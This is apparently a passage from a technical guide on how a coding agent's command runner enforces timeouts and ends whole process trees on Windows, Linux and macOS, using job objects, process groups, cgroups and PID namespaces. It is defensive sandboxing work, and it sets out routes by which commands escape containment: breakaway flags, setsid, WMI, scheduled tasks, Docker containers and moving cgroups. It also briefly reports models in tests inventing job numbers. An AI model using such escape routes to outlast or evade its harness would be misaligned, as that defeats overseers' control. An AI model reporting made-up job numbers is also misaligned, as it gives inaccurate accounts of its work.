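This can happen even when the tests pass. In a September 2026 copy of Python's source code in Chromium's repository, `communicate` reads to the end of the output before it waits for the process. If npm finishes successfully after ten seconds but the server keeps the pipe open, `communicate` still waits until 120 seconds have passed and then reports a timeout, even though the log shows that the tests passed.

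Node.js has a similar problem because it reports the end of a process and the closing of its output as separate events, `exit` and `close`. LM Studio's runner waits for `close`. If the first process has already ended when the timer fires, the runner kills nothing, because Windows may have reassigned its process ID to another program. A descendant that still holds the output pipe open can therefore keep the job unfinished past its deadline.

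The sketch avoids this by calling `end_tree` after every command, including successful ones, so that no descendant should be left holding the pipe. It also waits at most 2 seconds for the reader. If a process has escaped `end_tree`, the runner abandons the reader and returns the output it has. The runner must not close the pipe while the reader is still waiting on it. Sun (2021), in *sometimes ignores timeout in Windows*, shows that closing the pipe can also block on Windows.

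The runner can also send the output to a file. It then has no pipe to wait for, but it needs another way to limit the file's size, such as checking it every second. In a program the developer controls, the easiest fix is to start the server with its output redirected to a log file, so that it never receives the pipe.

### Python's timeout on each platform

Many runners rely only on the `timeout` option of Python's `subprocess.run` function. According to its documentation, Python kills the child process when the time runs out, but this applies only to the process Python started directly. With `shell=True`, that process is the shell, and the program the shell launched may keep running.

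When the timeout expires on Linux and macOS, `run` kills the process it started, waits for it to end and raises `TimeoutExpired` with the partial output attached. On Windows, before raising the exception, `run` calls `communicate` a second time to finish reading the output, and this call has no time limit. Sun explains that a descendant process that keeps the pipe open can therefore make `run` effectively ignore its timeout. Python's issue tracker lists versions 3.8 to 3.11 as affected. Sun proposed reading the output in small pieces that Python can cancel.

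Victor Stinner, a Python developer, describes the same hang in Python's *subprocess.run timeout does not function if shell=True and capture_output=True*. He says the hang occurs because, on Windows, Python reads in a separate thread that it can't interrupt.

| Situation | Linux and macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| `run` times out while a descendant holds the pipe | Returns control with an exception; the descendant keeps running | Waits until the descendant closes the pipe |
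| `communicate` times out | Raises an exception but kills nothing | Raises an exception but kills nothing |
| The program doesn't read a large input | The timeout works | The timeout may have no effect |

Developers who use `communicate` directly can run into the problem on any system. Python's documentation recommends killing the process after a timeout and calling `communicate` again to collect the remaining output. A contributor to Python's issue tracker objected that this second call may block indefinitely on Windows, Linux and macOS, even after the process has ended. A 2-second limit on the second call is a simple improvement, but on Windows it can lose the partial output, because Python's reader delivers text only once it reaches the end of the stream. The sketch uses its own reader to avoid this loss.

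On Linux and macOS, Python used to check repeatedly whether a process had ended. psutil's *From Python 3.3 to today* describes replacing those checks with notifications from the operating system, which Windows has used from the start. The repeated checks did no harm beyond using a little extra processor time, and replacing them doesn't solve the pipe problem.

### How long a call can really take

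With a limit of 120 seconds, the sketch can take up to 120 + 5 + 2 = 127 seconds. Three attempts at the same command can take up to 381 seconds, or more than six minutes, plus the time the model takes between attempts. With a limit of 600 seconds, three attempts can take up to 1,821 seconds, just over half an hour.

Any outer time limit, such as one on the whole tool call, must be longer than 127 seconds. If the harness times out after 120 seconds, just as the runner starts to clean up, the partial output never reaches the model.

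The 127 seconds exclude the time it takes to create the process. According to Python's documentation, many systems can't interrupt process creation, so the sketch starts counting once the process exists. The total also holds only if ending the process tree is almost instant. On Windows, LM Studio's runner ends the tree by starting a separate program, `taskkill`, and waits for it without a limit, so if `taskkill` got stuck, the runner would too.

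Running the same command three times, for six minutes in total, is rarely useful. A command that waited for a password the first time will probably wait again. The harness can allow one retry, then either require a change, such as running a single test file, or ask the user. It also needs a time limit for the whole task, since a model can otherwise run a hundred different commands that each stay within their own limit.

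### Defaults in current agents

Published defaults range from 30 seconds to no limit. The Claude Code figures below come from an independent guide by Machina, and Anthropic's documentation confirms that users can change the default. agent-code is an open-source coding agent written in Rust, and agent-exec is a separate program that runs commands for agents.

| Tool | Default limit | Maximum the model can request | Output returned or kept |
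|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's shell tool | 30 s | None documented | Not documented |
| PicoClaw's *exec* | 60 s | The model can't set it | 10,000 characters |
| ToolRegistry Hub | 120 s | None | 64 KB each for output and errors |
| Claude Code | 120 s | 600 s | Not given in the guide |
| agent-code | 120 s | 600 s | 256 KB |
| agent-exec | No limit; stops waiting after 10 s | None documented | 64 KB each, with full logs on disk |

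None of these sources gives measurements to justify its number. Thirty seconds is ample for `git log` but too short for many test suites. Setting a limit in each allowlist entry, based on the log from the trial period, is better than using one default for everything. If `npm test` normally takes 20 to 45 seconds, a limit of 120 seconds leaves a comfortable margin. The read-only git rule could have a limit of 10 seconds.

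### Soft timeouts and background jobs

A development server is supposed to keep running, and a large build may need an hour. But if every command had a one-hour timeout, any stuck command could block the agent for an hour.

A soft timeout ends the wait but leaves the command running. agent-exec waits 10 seconds by default, then returns the output so far and a job number that the model can use to check on the command later. Quick commands finish in that time and look like ordinary calls, and many startup errors show up by then too. In Cursor, the setting "Block Until ms" appears to work similarly. A user in the forum thread *Timeout setting on terminal/shell Agent tool* reports that it let the agent wait for a process that took 15 minutes, but that Cursor's Composer model couldn't use it.

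A command with a soft timeout still needs a hard one. agent-exec's `--timeout` option kills the job, but it is off by default, so a job the model never stops can run indefinitely. The result returned at the soft timeout must also make clear that the command is still running. Otherwise the model may treat the timeout as a failure and start the same server again, and the second copy will fail because the first is using the port.

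Managed background jobs are for long-running commands. In Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, the model starts a command and immediately receives a job number. It can then list jobs, read a job's output, wait for a job or stop it. Stopping a job also ends its child processes, and Docker's software ends any remaining jobs when the agent's session ends. The software keeps up to 10 MB of output per job. A call that waits for a job has a default soft limit of 60 seconds. For builds and other jobs that finish by themselves, the harness can notify the model at the end so that it doesn't have to keep checking. Claude Code's Monitor tool passes each line of output to the model as it appears, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*.

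On the laptop, the agent could start the test server as a background job and then run the tests against it. The server would have a job number, a log and somebody responsible for ending it. A hard limit of, say, two hours would stop the server if the session never closed properly. The allowlist has to apply to background jobs too, as Docker's command classification does, or the model could use them to start programs that the ordinary tool blocks.

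The runner should keep its list of jobs on disk and let the model query it. According to a comment in LM Studio's code, three models invented job numbers in tests instead of using the real ones. Even with the list, if LM Studio's runner restarts while a command is running, it marks the job as orphaned but can no longer end it. The operating system has to tie the processes to the runner for them to end when it does.

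### What a timeout can't undo

A timeout limits how long a harmful command can run, but it doesn't undo what the command has already done. A program can delete a folder or upload a password file in well under a second. If the command sent a remote server a request to change a database, the server may continue working on it after the timeout has ended the local program.

Killing a program can also cause damage. Git creates a file named `index.lock` while it updates its record of the project, and normally removes it afterwards. If the runner kills Git before then, the file stays, and later Git commands that need to update the record fail. An interrupted `npm install` can leave some packages missing or incomplete, and a program killed while saving a file may leave it half-written.

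The grace period prevents some of this, but only in programs that respond to the request to stop. A runner can reduce the rest by giving commands that write files a longer timeout and grace period than those that only read. Scripts the developer controls can write to a temporary file and rename it when complete, so a forced stop leaves the old version intact.

After a timeout, the agent should inspect the project before it tries again. `git status` shows which tracked files have changed, and deleting a half-installed package folder is usually safer than installing on top of it. The agent shouldn't automatically delete a leftover git lock file, because the developer may have another git command running in a different window. The runner first has to be sure that every process from the timed-out command is gone.

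## Ending the whole process tree on Windows with a job object

The developer has to write `end_tree`, the function in the timeout sketch that forcibly ends a command and all its descendants. On Windows, the function could simply end npm's process, or use a Windows tool to search for npm's descendants and end them, but either method can leave the test server running. A job object is more reliable because Windows keeps track of which processes belong to the job.

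### What survives when npm ends

If the tests hang until the deadline, the runner ends the Node.js process that is running npm. Node.js starts other programs through the libuv library, which creates its own job object for each Node.js process. When the Node.js process ends, Windows also ends the programs in that job, including the cmd.exe that npm started.

The test program and the server both keep running. According to a comment in the copy of libuv in Google's Fuchsia repository, the job covers only the processes that Node.js starts itself, not the ones those processes start. Since cmd.exe started the test program, the test program is outside npm's job. One reason for this limit was compatibility with versions of Windows that allowed each process only one job.

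A Node.js process's descendants end with it only if each process in the chain is a Node.js program that started the next one in the ordinary way. According to a comment in LM Studio's runner, the descendants always end, but npm doesn't meet this condition because it puts cmd.exe in the middle of the chain.

When the tests pass, the test program exits on its own. It is a Node.js program too, so a server it had started in the ordinary way would end with it. In the example, the server survives because the test program starts it with Node.js's `detached` option, which keeps a process out of libuv's job. The server would also survive if the test program started it through a shell.

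### Why taskkill can miss the server

Windows comes with a program called taskkill, whose `/T` option ends a process and its descendants. LM Studio's runner uses it. taskkill finds the descendants through parent process numbers, which Windows stores with each process:

| Process | Number | Parent's number |
|---|---|---|
| node.exe, running npm | 4100 | The runner's |
| cmd.exe | 4210 | 4100 |
| node.exe, running the tests | 4320 | 4210 |
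| node.exe, running the server | 4400 | 4320 |

While all four are running, a search that starts at 4100 can find every one. But according to *Chapter 5. Jobs*, from an O'Reilly book on Windows programming, Windows doesn't maintain a parent/child relationship between processes. The numbers only record which process started which. If the test program has ended, its row is gone, and that row was the only link between cmd.exe and the server. Killing the processes the search finds then ends npm and cmd.exe but leaves the server running. This could happen if the project's test script runs a second program after the tests and that program hangs.

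If npm has ended, as it has after a successful run, the search can't safely start from its process ID, because Windows may have given that ID to another process. If taskkill is missing or fails, LM Studio's runner ends only the first process and leaves any others running. A process that starts while taskkill is working may also keep running.

A job object keeps track of its processes without relying on parent process IDs. Microsoft (2013) demonstrates this with a small program that starts a command prompt in a job and waits for the job to empty. The user opens Notepad from the prompt and then closes the prompt. The program keeps waiting until the user closes Notepad too, even though Notepad's parent has already exited.

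### The procedure in code

The runner creates a new job for each command. The Python code below uses two add-on packages, pywin32 for calling Windows functions and psutil for managing processes. It leaves out the imports, working folder and environment.

```
# 1. create the job
job = CreateJobObject(None, "")

# 2. end its processes when the last handle closes
info = QueryInformationJobObject(job, JobObjectExtendedLimitInformation)
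info["BasicLimitInformation"]["LimitFlags"] = (
    JOB_OBJECT_LIMIT_KILL_ON_JOB_CLOSE)
SetInformationJobObject(job, JobObjectExtendedLimitInformation, info)

# 3. start the program suspended, assign it, then let it run
process = Popen(args, stdin=DEVNULL, stdout=PIPE, stderr=STDOUT,
                creationflags=CREATE_SUSPENDED)
try:
    AssignProcessToJobObject(job, int(process._handle))
    psutil.Process(process.pid).resume()
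except BaseException:
    process.kill()
    raise
```

**Creating the job.** `CreateJobObject` returns a handle, the reference a program uses to work with a Windows object. Passing `None` keeps other processes from inheriting this handle. Passing an empty string leaves the job unnamed, and according to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, a program can open an existing job only by name.

With the `JOB_OBJECT_LIMIT_KILL_ON_JOB_CLOSE` flag set, Windows ends every process in the job when the last handle to the job closes. In pywin32, the handle closes when Python discards the `job` variable, so the runner must keep that variable for as long as the command should run.

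**Placing the program in the job.** A suspended process exists but hasn't executed any of its own code. The runner assigns it to the job and only then lets it run. Any process it later starts in the normal way joins the job automatically. If the assignment or the resumption fails, the runner ends the process, as the C code in Microsoft's *Destroying all child processes (and grandchildren) when the parent exits* does too. (`_handle` is an internal part of Python's `Popen`, so a Python update could break this line.)

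Since Windows 10, a program can do the third step in a single call. It passes Windows a list of attributes for the new process, one of which names the job. In C, without the setup and error checks, the call looks like this:

```
UpdateProcThreadAttribute(attributes, 0,
    PROC_THREAD_ATTRIBUTE_JOB_LIST, &job, sizeof job, NULL, NULL);
startup.lpAttributeList = attributes;
CreateProcessW(program, command_line, NULL, NULL, TRUE,
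    EXTENDED_STARTUPINFO_PRESENT | CREATE_UNICODE_ENVIRONMENT,
    environment, folder, &startup.StartupInfo, &process);
```

Microsoft (2023) states that Windows assigns the process to the job before the process's first thread can run. This method is better in any language that can make the call. Python's `subprocess` module has no option for it, so a Python runner has to use a suspended start or a small helper written in another language.

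At the deadline, after the grace period, the runner ends the job and waits for it to empty:

```
# 4 and 5. end every process, then wait until none is left
def end_tree(job):
    TerminateJobObject(job, 1)
    end = monotonic() + 2
    while active_processes(job) > 0:
        if monotonic() >= end:
            return False
        sleep(0.02)
    return True
```

The `active_processes` function gets the number of running processes in the job from `QueryInformationJobObject`. The 1 is the exit code for the processes that Windows ends. If npm has already exited with code 0, it keeps that code.

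The wait can add 2 seconds to the 127 seconds in the timeout sketch, so any outer limit has to be longer than 129 seconds. If the function returns False, the runner should tell the model that something is still running and should not start the same command again.

### Finding out when a job is empty

Windows signals a job's handle only when the job exceeds a processor-time limit, so a program that waits on the handle instead of counting processes never wakes up if the processes exit normally. Microsoft's *How do I wait until all processes in a job have exited?* traces this to the original purpose of job objects, which was to stop short-lived server programs from running out of control.

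Windows can also send a message whenever a process in the job starts or exits. But Microsoft warns on its reference page that Windows doesn't guarantee delivery of these messages, and one missing message can leave a runner waiting forever. Gamari, who works on a Haskell library for starting programs, saw processes hang while waiting for such a job and suspected lost messages. The library now lists the processes in the job, waits for one to finish, and repeats this until none are left.

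The messages are still useful for logging, because a gap in a log does less harm than a runner that never returns. Microsoft recommends them for recording which processes a plug-in starts, and a command runner could record what `npm test` runs in the same way.

### How the example ends

On the laptop, the tests pass and npm exits with code zero. The server is still in the job, since `detached` keeps it out of libuv's job but not out of the runner's. Before calling `end_tree`, the runner reads the job's list of processes and finds the server there. It then ends the job and returns a result like this:

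```
outcome      finished
exit code    0
ended        1 leftover process: node.exe (4400)
```

Without the last line, the model might try to open a page on a server that is no longer running. If the agent needs the server for its next step, it should start the server as a background job. The runner then gives the server its own job object and keeps the object's handle open for as long as the server should run.

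Some programs deliberately leave helper processes running to make the next command faster. Gradle, a build tool for Java, does this with a background process called a daemon. If the agent's command started the daemon, it ends with the job, and the agent's next build starts more slowly. This small delay is worth accepting to be sure that nothing is left running.

### What goes wrong when assignment is late

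Some runners start a program normally and assign it to the job a moment later. The program may have started a child by then. Assigning a process to a job doesn't add its existing children, so that child stays outside the job, along with everything it starts.

If npm started cmd.exe before the assignment, the job would contain only npm. At the deadline, `TerminateJobObject` would end npm, the job's count of active processes would fall to zero, and the runner would report success while the tests were still running. This is rare, because Node.js takes a while to load npm and the assignment is very quick. But on a busy computer, Windows may pause the runner between the two calls, and a small program can start a child almost immediately.

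aube, which runs the scripts of JavaScript packages, accepts this risk. Its source code argues that the gap matters only for the shell that aube starts directly, which aube can end by other means. This overlooks a program that the shell starts before the assignment. OpenParallax, an agent harness, also assigns its agent process after starting it, and its documentation claims that a process must be running before it can join a job. A suspended process can join too, as Microsoft's code shows.

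Assigning a process to the job late also weakens memory limits. According to Microsoft's *AssignProcessToJobObject function (jobapi2.h)*, Windows doesn't examine the memory operations a process performed before it joined the job.

If the runner starts a process suspended and crashes before assigning it to the job, the process stays suspended and nothing terminates it. It never runs, so it can't damage files, but it takes up memory. Microsoft's *A more direct and mistake-free way of creating a process* reports that customers had found many abandoned suspended processes on their servers, probably for this reason. Naming the job in the attribute list also prevents this problem.

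### When the harness crashes

If the harness crashes in the middle of a command, or the developer ends it from Task Manager, its cleanup code never runs. Windows still closes all the harness's handles, including the one to the job, and the kill-on-close flag then makes Windows end every process in the job.

*Fix orphaned backend processes on Windows using Job Objects* (Green, 2025), posted to PostgreSQL's mailing list, proposes the same remedy for PostgreSQL, a database whose main process starts a separate process for each connection. According to the proposal, ending the main process by force leaves the others running, and the locks and shared memory they hold prevent a clean restart. PostgreSQL's existing safeguards depend on the main process running code as it exits, which it can't do in a crash. The proposal was still awaiting review in February 2026.

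The protection fails if a child process inherits the job handle. Windows ends the processes only when the last handle closes, so the child's copy keeps them running after the harness crashes. Barré, in *Killing all child processes when the parent exits (Job Object)*, turns inheritance off for this reason. A developer can easily miss the mistake because `TerminateJobObject` still works, so ordinary timeouts work and the fault appears only after a crash. An inherited handle could also let the command change the job's limits.

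The command has to inherit the pipe for its output, so the C call passes `TRUE`, which lets the new process inherit every handle marked as inheritable. The job handle must not be marked inheritable. The attribute list can also name exactly which handles the process receives. This is a good precaution in a harness that runs several commands at once, since one command could otherwise hold another's output pipe open.

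### Jobs inside other jobs

Before Windows 8, a process could belong to only one job, and assigning it to a second failed with an "access denied" error. This was a common problem because Windows itself puts some programs in jobs. Microsoft Learn's *job object insanity* lists those launched through the Run As command, Task Scheduler or a Remote Desktop setting. A harness started in one of these ways would already be in a job, and so would its commands.

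Since Windows 8, jobs can be nested. Each inner job contains some of the processes of the job around it. If a harness is already in a job, the runner can create a new, empty job and assign npm to it, and Windows places the new job inside the old one. Programs that the runner starts can create their own jobs in the same way. For `npm test`, the result is:

```
runner's job: kill on close, no breakaway
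├── node.exe, running npm
├── node.exe, running the tests
├── node.exe, running the detached server
└── npm's own job: kill on close, breakaway allowed
    └── cmd.exe
```

According to Microsoft's *Nested Jobs*, when a program ends a job, Windows also ends the processes in every job nested inside it, starting with the innermost. An inner job's limits on memory use or processor time per process can be stricter than the outer job's, but not looser. A command therefore can't escape the runner's memory limit by creating a job with a higher one.

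Jobs can't be nested if either one restricts the user interface, for example by blocking access to the clipboard. A developer who adds such a restriction to the runner's job should check that build tools still work, because many create their own jobs.

### The flags that let a process leave

A process can't leave a job it has joined, but a job can allow new child processes to start outside it. This is called breakaway, and Windows has two flags for it. With `JOB_OBJECT_LIMIT_BREAKAWAY_OK`, a child starts outside the job if its parent requests this when creating it. With `JOB_OBJECT_LIMIT_SILENT_BREAKAWAY_OK`, every child automatically starts outside the job. libuv sets both flags.

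A command runner should set neither. In nested jobs, a new process leaves each job that allows breakaway, starting with the innermost, until it reaches one that doesn't. When cmd.exe starts the test program, the test program leaves npm's own job but stays in the runner's. If the runner's job also had silent breakaway, the test program and the server would be outside both jobs, and `end_tree` would not terminate them.

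Even the flag that lets a child process leave the job only on request is risky, because ordinary programs make that request. For years, programs built on Cygwin, a collection of Unix tools for Windows, started their children outside the job whenever the job allowed breakaway. This worked around a Windows compatibility service that could use enough memory and processor time to make the computer stop responding. Vinschen (2026), in *Cygwin*, removed the workaround in January because almost no programs still needed it, but older copies remain in use. Git for Windows includes Unix tools built on a relative of Cygwin, so a JavaScript developer may well have such programs installed without knowing it.

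If the job does not allow breakaway, a program that tries to start a child process outside the job may fail with an error. If the agent needs that program, the developer can give the program its own allowlist entry and a job with different flags, instead of loosening the restrictions on every command.

### Limits on processes, memory and processor time

The structure that holds the kill-on-close flag can also hold resource limits. processkit, a Rust library for running programs, sets its memory and process-count limits there. Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_LIMIT_INFORMATION structure (winnt.h)* describes what happens when a job reaches each limit. The values in the last column are only a starting point for a small project:

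| Limit | When the job reaches it | Value for `npm test` |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processes running at once | Windows ends the process that exceeds the limit | 64 |
| Memory, for each process or the whole job | A request for more memory fails | 4 GB for the whole job |
| Processor time for each process | Windows ends that process | None |
| Processor time for the whole job | By default, Windows ends every process in the job | 10 minutes |

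The process limit stops a program that keeps starting copies of itself. OpenParallax sets it to 1 for its agent process so that the agent can't start any programs. A limit of 1 would stop `npm test` immediately, because npm needs cmd.exe and cmd.exe needs Node.js. If Windows ends a process for exceeding the limit, that process still counts towards the total until every handle to it has closed. If the runner leaves such a handle open, the job may accept no more processes.

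A program that reaches the memory limit usually crashes with a memory error in the output. The model may mistake this for a fault in the project and spend several attempts looking for it, so the result should state the runner's limit.

Windows adds up the resources used by all the processes in a job, including those that have ended. The runner can log these totals during the trial period so that the developer can set each limit well above the highest normal value.

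The processor-time limits can't replace the wall-clock timeout, because they don't count time spent waiting. They count only user-mode time, which is the time the processor spends running a program's own code, not the work Windows does for it. Windows also checks these limits only periodically, so a program can exceed them somewhat.

When a program sets a time limit for the whole job, Windows adds the time that processes in the job have already used. In Microsoft's example, someone sets a limit of 1 minute on a job containing a process that has used 5 minutes, so Windows enforces a limit of 6 minutes. A runner avoids this by setting the limit before it starts the command.

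### How Cargo, Aspire and aube use jobs

Cargo, the build tool for Rust, uses a job to make Ctrl+C end a whole build. On Linux and macOS, Ctrl+C reaches every process in the group, but on Windows it would end only Cargo. In Rust's *cargo/util/job.rs*, Cargo creates a job with the kill-on-close flag and adds itself, so every compiler and test program it starts joins too. Before exiting normally, Cargo removes the flag so that anything still running survives.

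The version of this file in Rust's online documentation allows breakaway on request, but a copy in a repository that Google hosts for Rust doesn't, and its comments don't mention breakaway. The Google copy is probably older. Developers can check the source code for their installed version of Cargo to see what it does.

The command-line program for Aspire, Microsoft's toolkit for applications made of several services, creates one job and keeps it until the program exits. According to the source file *WindowsConsoleProcessJob.cs*, the job is a fallback in case the program crashes. Normally the program asks its child processes to shut down cleanly, and the comments warn against closing the job during this shutdown because Windows would then end the children by force. Aspire allows breakaway so that one component can outlive the command-line program and clean up after it. The program names the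 job in the attribute list, so child processes start in the job instead of being assigned to it afterwards.

aube comes closest to what a command runner needs. Package scripts that it started through cmd.exe often started further programs, such as a compiler. When one script failed and aube stopped the others, it ended only their shells. Users saw aube exit with an error while a build kept printing to the screen. aube now puts the shell into a job and closes the job when the script is over, whether the script succeeded, failed or was interrupted.

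| | Cargo | Aspire | aube |
|---|---|---|---|
| First process in the job | Cargo itself | A program that Aspire starts | The shell that runs a script |
| Assignment | While Cargo is running | At creation | After the shell has started |
| Breakaway on request | Allowed in the online version | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Leftover processes after a normal run | Survive | Aspire's own shutdown should end them | End with the job |
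| If Windows can't create the job | Continues without one | Stops with an error | Returns an error to the calling code |

A command runner should assign each process to its job at creation, as Aspire does, and should refuse breakaway and clean up after every run, as aube does. Copying Cargo's code would be a mistake, even though it is short and well tested, because it ignores errors. Cargo's developers chose this so that Cargo wouldn't fail on older versions of Windows, which might not support nested jobs. If a command runner can't create its job, it should refuse to run the command, since it would have no reliable way to end the command later.

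If the agent runs Cargo, Cargo's job is nested inside the runner's job. If Cargo exits normally and leaves a test server running, the server stays in the runner's job, and `end_tree` ends it.

### What a job doesn't cover

A job controls how long processes run and how much memory and processor time they use, but not which files they open or which computers they contact. According to OpenParallax's documentation, when the harness starts on Windows, it tests whether the job prevents the agent from starting cmd.exe, but therefore skips its tests of file and network access. It relies on its own checks to restrict that access on Windows, whereas on Linux and macOS it also uses operating-system limits.

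Some processes also start outside the job. A process joins automatically if a program already in the job creates it, but a program can also ask a Windows service to start a process, which then belongs to the service. Microsoft documents this for Windows Management Instrumentation, the same interface that let PowerShell code start programs outside the process tree. Scheduled tasks also start outside the job, as do containers that a test starts through Docker, because the job includes only the docker command that requests the container.

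A command can also hand work to a process that was already running. For example, a Gradle daemon may still be running in the background after a developer's earlier build. If the agent then runs a build under the same account, Gradle may pass it to that daemon, which is outside the job and isn't subject to its limits. Turning off the daemon for the agent's commands avoids this.

If the agent has its own Windows account, the runner can search for other leftover processes under that account after each command. The function `IsProcessInJob` shows whether a process belongs to one of the runner's jobs. Any process that doesn't is a stray, and the runner can end or report it. This search won't find a process that a service started under the service's own account. To prevent such processes, the administrator has to deny the agent's account permission to create scheduled tasks, start containers or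 use the management interface.

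## Ending the whole process tree on Linux and macOS

`end_tree` needs different code on Linux and macOS, because neither system has job objects. Most runners on these systems send a signal to a process group, which ends npm, its shell and the test program but misses the detached server. Linux has stronger mechanisms that also end the server, but macOS lacks them.

### The usual procedure

A signal is a numbered notification that the kernel delivers to a process. A program can handle or ignore SIGTERM, the request to stop, but not SIGKILL, which makes the kernel end the process without running any more of its code.

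A process group is a set of processes that a program can signal with one call, `killpg`. According to the reference site Knowledge Bits, each group belongs to a session, and a group's number is the process ID of its leader. A session typically holds everything a user has started from one terminal window. A new process joins its parent's group and session by default.

The runner starts the command in a new session, asks the whole group to stop, waits, and then ends the group by force. In Python, the relevant parts of the timeout sketch become:

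```
process = Popen(args, stdin=DEVNULL, stdout=PIPE, stderr=STDOUT,
                start_new_session=True)

def request_stop(process):
    killpg(process.pid, SIGTERM)

def end_tree(process):
    killpg(process.pid, SIGKILL)
```

The `start_new_session` option makes the new process call `setsid` before it runs npm. GNU's *Process Group Functions* explains that this call makes the process the leader of a new session and a new process group, whose ID is the same as the process's own. Without the option, npm would stay in the harness's group, and a signal to end that group would end the harness too.

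A new session also has no terminal to read from, so sudo fails with an error instead of waiting for a password.

The sketch stops waiting as soon as npm exits, so SIGKILL may reach the test program while it is still saving its work. To give the whole group the full grace period, the runner can call `killpg` with signal 0, which sends no signal but fails once the group is empty. When the call fails for that reason, the runner should treat the shutdown as complete and stop using the group ID, because the kernel may reuse it.

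### Why the detached server survives

On Linux and macOS, Node.js's `detached` option makes the server call `setsid` too. On Linux, the processes might then have these numbers:

| Process | Process ID | Group | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| node, running npm | 5100 | 5100 | 5100 |
| sh | 5110 | 5100 | 5100 |
| node, running the tests | 5120 | 5100 | 5100 |
| node, running the server | 5130 | 5130 | 5130 |

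A signal to group 5100 ends the first three processes but doesn't reach the server. The server is a counterexample to the claim in PicoClaw's documentation, *exec*, that running each command in its own process group ensures that all child processes end. Background services such as databases often call `setsid` too, so that they keep running after the user closes the terminal.

A process can also leave its group without leaving the session. Some shells move processes between groups when they build pipelines, according to Arch Linux's manual page for `setpgid`. Unix has no call that signals a whole session, but a Linux runner can look up the session number of every running process. This finds processes that a shell has moved, but it doesn't find the server.

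Searching by parent process ID fails for the same reason as on Windows. When the test program ends, the kernel gives the server a new parent, often process 1, so the server can no longer be traced to npm. The kernel also doesn't end the server when its process group loses its last link to the session that started it. According to the Linux man page *setpgid(2)*, the kernel sends a hangup signal to such a group only if a member is suspended, and the server is still running.

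### Control groups

A Linux control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the kernel tracks independently of process groups and sessions. In cgroup v2, the current version, every process belongs to exactly one cgroup, and a new process starts in its parent's (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). Calling `setsid` doesn't change a process's cgroup, so the server stays in the same one as npm.

Programs manage cgroups through folders and files, usually under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. In the code below, `SUBTREE` is the part of that folder tree that the harness controls:

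```
group = Path("/sys/fs/cgroup") / SUBTREE / "command-17"
group.mkdir()
process = Popen([JOIN, str(group / "cgroup.procs"), *args],
                stdin=DEVNULL, stdout=PIPE, stderr=STDOUT,
                start_new_session=True)

def end_tree(group):
    (group / "cgroup.kill").write_text("1")
    end = monotonic() + 2
    while "populated 1" in (group / "cgroup.events").read_text():
        if monotonic() >= end:
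            return False
        sleep(0.02)
    group.rmdir()
    return True
```

`JOIN` is a small helper the developer writes. It moves itself into the cgroup by writing its process ID to `cgroup.procs`, then replaces itself with npm. As with a job object, moving a process doesn't move its existing children, but the helper has none. In languages that can call the kernel directly, the developer can skip the helper and use the `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` flag to create the process inside the cgroup.

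Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup and in any cgroups below it. Heo states that this also handles processes that start during the operation and attempts to move processes to other cgroups. The `populated` entry in `cgroup.events` changes to 0 when no live process remains.

Kernels before version 5.14 lack the `cgroup.kill` file, which Brauner (2021) documented in a May 2021 patch. On those kernels, the runner can write 1 to `cgroup.freeze` to suspend the processes and then send SIGKILL to each one, since Heo confirms that a fatal signal still kills a frozen process.

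The harness doesn't need administrator rights, but it needs write access to part of the cgroup tree. On most Linux distributions, the service manager systemd can grant this access when it starts the harness. To move a process, the harness also needs write access to `cgroup.procs` in the nearest cgroup that contains both the process's current cgroup and the destination. A harness started from a remote login may lack that access even if it owns the destination.

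The same rule lets a command running under the harness's account move itself into another cgroup in the subtree, perhaps the harness's own, where `cgroup.kill` on the original cgroup will miss it. Ordinary build tools don't do this, but hostile code could. Running commands under a separate account or in a sandbox that blocks writes to the cgroup files prevents this.

Like job objects, cgroups can limit memory and the number of processes. A cgroup can distribute memory among its children only if it contains no processes itself, so the harness has to run in its own child cgroup, alongside those of its commands.

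### Process-number namespaces

A process ID (PID) namespace gives a group of processes its own numbering, starting at 1. According to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, when process 1 ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to all the others in the namespace. A process's namespace is fixed when the process is created, so the server can't leave it by calling `setsid` or losing its parent. Processes inside also can't see or signal those outside, so a command can't kill the harness.

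The standard Linux program `unshare` can create such a namespace. A runner could start each command with this argument list:

```
setpriv  --pdeathsig  KILL
unshare  --user  --map-current-user  --pid  --kill-child  --mount-proc
INIT  PROGRAM  ARGUMENTS
```

Creating a PID namespace normally requires administrator rights. The `--user` option avoids this by first creating a user namespace, in which an ordinary account has the necessary rights. Some distributions and containers block user namespaces for ordinary accounts, in which case the runner should refuse the command or use a cgroup. `--mount-proc` gives the namespace its own view of the running processes, so tools such as `ps` work correctly.

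`INIT` stands for a small program, such as tini, that runs as process 1 and starts npm. npm could be process 1 itself, but the kernel delivers a signal to process 1 only if the program has set up a handler for it, so SIGTERM would have no effect on a program without one. SIGKILL from outside the namespace always works. Process 1 also becomes the parent of orphans in the namespace and should collect their exit codes, which most programs aren't written to do.

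The earlier `end_tree` works unchanged with this launch, because the runner's SIGKILL reaches process 1 and the kernel then kills the remaining processes. When npm exits normally, tini exits too, and the kernel immediately kills the leftover server.

### A published set-up for command-line agents

In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained a language model to search and edit files by writing bash commands. The model could take up to six steps per task, and each command had a 10-second time limit. This kind of training runs so many commands that even occasional leftover processes would add up.

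A launcher starts each command through `unshare` with an empty standard input. The command gets a new user namespace and a network namespace that cuts off outside connections. The process then gives up the ability to gain privileges, limits its file access with Landlock (a Linux sandbox feature), changes to the task's folder and runs the command with `/bin/bash -lc`. A watchdog in the parent process collects the output. At the deadline, it terminates "the entire new session" and reports only a timeout, without partial output.

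Su and Wen say this prevents background jobs from surviving past their turn. Since Unix can't signal a session, the watchdog probably signals the process group, and a program that calls `setsid` would escape it. The watchdog also acts only when time runs out. If bash exits early and leaves behind a program whose output goes to a file, Su and Wen describe nothing that would end it, and it could change the task's files while the next command runs. The set-up already creates a user namespace, so adding a PID namespace would take only a few more options to `unshare` and no extra privileges.

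### When the harness crashes

A command can keep running after the harness exits, whether it is in a process group or a cgroup. After a crash, the cgroup's folder remains, so a restarted harness can find it and end the command by writing 1 to `cgroup.kill`. If the harness runs as a systemd service, systemd by default ends any processes left in the service's cgroup.

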